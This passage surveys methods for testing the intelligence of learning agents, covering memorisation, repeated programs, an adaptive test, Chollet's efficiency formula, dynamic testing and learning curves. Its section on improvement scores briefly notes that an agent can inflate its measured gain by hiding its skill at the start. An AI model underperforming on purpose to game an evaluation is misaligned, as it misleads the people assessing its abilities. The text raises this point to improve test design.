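Keeping test programs that also appeared in training preserves the programs' weights but rewards memorization. For example, a recorder on the invented machine stores the best actions for each program it meets in training. It earns the full reward when one of those programs comes up again and nothing in any other program. A general learner remembers nothing between episodes and earns 0.5 in every program. After 1,000 training samples, the recorder scores 0.30 and the general learner 0.50. After 100,000, the recorder scores 0.55 and the general learner still scores 0.50. If the examiner removes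 the repeated programs from the test, the recorder scores zero however long it trains.

The recorder is a small version of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block used to criticise the Turing test. Block's machine holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, so it seems intelligent without thinking. Legg and Hutter accept that the objection also applies to Υ. But an agent with a very high Υ succeeds in a huge range of environments, and for their purposes it doesn't matter whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

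On this view, the recorder's 0.55 is a legitimate score. The examiner draws the test programs independently of the training programs, so 0.55 is what the recorder would earn on fresh draws from this machine. But the reply applies to a table that covers a huge range of environments, and the recorder's table covers only one machine's common programs. On a machine that shares none of those programs, the recorder would have to start over. An examiner who wants to predict an agent's performance on one distribution can therefore keep the repeats, but one who wants evidence of an ability to learn has good reason to remove them.

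Test designers have differed on whether the same program can appear more than once. Legg and Veness allow repeats in the AIQ sample because short programs get their extra weight through repetition. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe forbid them because an agent could learn repeated environments by rote. They concede that without repeats, a random sample becomes almost a list of environments from simple to complex, the situation where Legg and Hutter wanted a reset. Even with a ban on repeated programs, an environment can easily repeat by accident, because two different programs can produce the same environment and no general procedure can detect when they do.

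Dowe had earlier proposed dealing with look-up tables in the Turing test more directly, by requiring a compressed representation of the subject matter. A universal test could likewise reject agents that store too much data. The examiner would then have to inspect the agent's inner workings, which are deliberately left out of the definition of Υ, and would exclude some agents that know a lot for good reasons.

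A less drastic solution is to keep every draw but report separate averages for familiar and new programs. After 1,000 samples, the recorder would score 1 on familiar programs and 0 on new ones, while the general learner would score 0.5 on both. The overall score remains correct, and the separate averages show where it comes from. The examiner has to store the training programs and run more episodes to make both averages precise, and the average for new programs will mostly reflect long programs.

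### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for any agent, including animals and very fast or very slow machines, and that an examiner could stop at any time. Their "anytime" test has no separate training phase. It starts with the simplest environments and the shortest episodes, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose an unused environment at the current level of complexity, ξ.
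2. Run the agent in it for the current length of time and record its average reward r, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. Change the complexity level from ξ to ξ + ξ · r/2.
4. Make the next episode 50% longer.

The final score is the average of the recorded rewards. An agent that gets 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10, and one that then gets −0.5 drops to 7.5. Worse failures cause larger drops, so an agent can't return to easy environments without losing a lot of reward. An agent that earns a perfect 1 at level 8 goes to level 12 and must score −0.67 there to return to level 8.

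A random agent must average zero reward in the environments, and an agent's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards. The second condition excludes the permanent heavens and hells that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. An agent can still make an irreversible mistake, as long as it can do better or worse afterwards.

The description of the test includes no reset of the agent, and the ban on repeats would be unnecessary if there were one, so this is a form of carry-over. But agents get different training, because a strong agent soon moves on to practising in complex environments while a weak one stays in simple ones. This saves time, since no agent spends long on environments that are far too easy or too hard for it. However, the score doesn't estimate Υ_m for any m, and two agents with equal averages may have faced very different environments.

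Very short early episodes also cause problems. If episodes start at a microsecond and grow by half each time, an hour-long test has room for only about 53 environments, and each of the first 31 lasts less than a fifth of a second. A person would score roughly zero in those 31, which make up more than half of the average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say the examiner can choose other starting values when something is known about the agent, and they also give a version that counts interactions instead of seconds. Starting at one second would suit people much better, but it partly gives up the aim of testing an unknown agent without assuming anything about its speed.

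### Scoring how efficiently an agent learns

Chollet's measure asks how much a system had to know and experience in order to reach a given level of skill. The more it needed, the lower its score. For a set of tasks, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The sum covers every possible course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill. The terms mean the following:

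- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the examiner places on solving it.
- p(C) is the probability of that course of training. Training that fails adds nothing, so an unreliable learner scores lower.
- P stands for priors, the share of the information in the task's shortest solution that the system already has before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, as a multiple of the information in the solution. If a slow learner needs the same information twice, it counts twice.
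- GD stands for generalisation difficulty. Take the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training, and add everything the untrained system contains. GD is the share of the solution that is still missing.

All amounts of information are Kolmogorov complexities. In an invented example, the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. Three systems learn to solve it equally well and always succeed, and ω and θ are both 1.

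| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The quick learner starts with 20 of the 100 bits and takes the other 80 from its training. The slow learner must receive each of those 80 bits twice. The well-prepared system needs little training because its designer had already supplied 70 bits. A trained score such as Υ_m would be the same for all three on this task, since it measures only what an agent can do once training ends.

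Chollet assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, so his formula gives no credit for learning across tasks, though he says it could be extended to do so. One can also apply the formula to a universal test by treating the whole series of sampled programs as one task. P is then the knowledge of the reference machine that the designer built into the agent, and E is what the agent learns about that machine from the training samples. An AIXI that shares the test's machine has the highest possible Υ, but the formula would lower its score because it already knows nearly everything that the training could teach it.

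Nobody can calculate these quantities, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The formula also needs its own reference machine, and the choice of machine determines which solution is shortest. Program lengths enter the formula as ratios rather than exponents, so a difference of a few bits will often matter less than in Υ, but changing the machine could still make a completely different solution the shortest. Chollet therefore treats the formula as a guide and recommends a simpler comparison. The examiner picks systems with similar prior knowledge, fixes a level of skill that all of them can reach, and ranks them by how much experience they need to reach it. Chollet thinks the tasks should be human in scope, because people have no meaningful way to assess intelligence on a single universal scale.

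*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles. Random programs would widen the range of tasks but would add tasks that few people care about.

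Efficiency distinguishes systems that a plain score treats as equal. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC benchmarks, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by more than a factor of a thousand. The survey compared the cost of running the systems, whereas Chollet's formula accounts for their priors and experience, which are far harder to measure.

### Measuring improvement under instruction

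Psychologists have more experience with tests that include training. An ordinary reasoning test gives no feedback, and the examiner often isn't allowed to help. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* calls the result a snapshot of what someone has already acquired. Dynamic tests, the human precedent for carry-over, include feedback, hints or lessons. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in the gap between what children can do alone and what they can do with help. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, a study from 2026, describes the aim of dynamic testing as measuring the ability to learn instead of the current level of an ability.

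A common design has one test before the training and another after it. In *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, some of the children received graduated prompts between the two tests, while a control group took only the tests. The trained children improved more than the control group, but they had also spent more time on analogies, so part of the gain may have come from exposure rather than the prompts.

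An examiner can control for exposure more easily with artificial agents because they can be copied. One copy trains on programs from the test's machine, and another trains for just as long on programs from an unrelated machine. If both improve equally, the agent has probably learned something general, such as how to explore. If only the first improves, it has learned about the test's machine. This method doubles the amount of training, and someone has to decide which machine counts as unrelated.

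*Static and Dynamic Assessment of Intelligence in ADHD Subtypes* describes another dynamic test, which checks whether children can go beyond what they have practised. It has seven problems for the learning phase and seven for a transfer phase, which uses the same rules plus a new one. When children took the test again a month later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.71, so a test that includes learning can give fairly stable rankings. A universal test could copy the transfer phase by adding an instruction to the reference machine after training. An agent that had memorised common programs would lose part of its advantage, but the transfer score would apply to a slightly different machine from the one the agent trained on.

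Improvement alone is a poor score for artificial agents. An AIXI that shares the test's machine can't improve, so it would score zero, the same as an agent that always presses the same button. In the two-button game, a learner with a badly mismatched prior gains 0.79 from ten episodes, mostly because it starts so badly. Worse, as Schaul and colleagues point out, an agent can show a large improvement by hiding its skill at the start. The examiner can avoid these problems by scoring the agent's level after training and reporting the gain only as additional information.

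### A curve instead of a single score

A single score taken after training depends on when the examiner stops the training. For example, a hypothetical Agent A might learn quickly but soon stop improving, while Agent B starts badly but eventually overtakes it.

| Training episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
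| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The curves cross at about 230 episodes, so an examiner who allows 100 training episodes will report that A is better, and one who allows 1,000 will report that B is. Each report is correct for the score measured. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe draw a similar pair of curves for two agents within one environment, whereas a training phase produces the pattern across a whole test. In their example, an eager agent scores better at first, but another, which perhaps takes more risks early on to learn the environment, eventually overtakes it.

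Chollet's comparison at a fixed level of skill doesn't settle the matter either. A learns more efficiently up to 0.5, which it reaches in about 20 episodes while B needs about 133. At 0.7 the agents can't be compared this way, because B gets there after 600 episodes and A never does. Letting both agents keep their memory through 1,000 scored episodes gives averages of 0.59 for A and 0.63 for B. This is a compromise between early and late performance, but the result still depends on the choice of 1,000.

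Publishing the whole curve of scores against training shows how much the ranking depends on the amount of training. The examiner can get every point on an agent's curve from one training run of 10,000 episodes by saving copies of the agent along the way and scoring each copy on the same test programs. Most of the extra work is in the scoring, but the examiner should repeat the whole procedure with several random sets of training programs, because one lucky set can shift the entire curve. People and animals can't be copied, so to compare them with machines, an examiner would need a different group for each amount of training or would have to accept that each test is also practice for the next.
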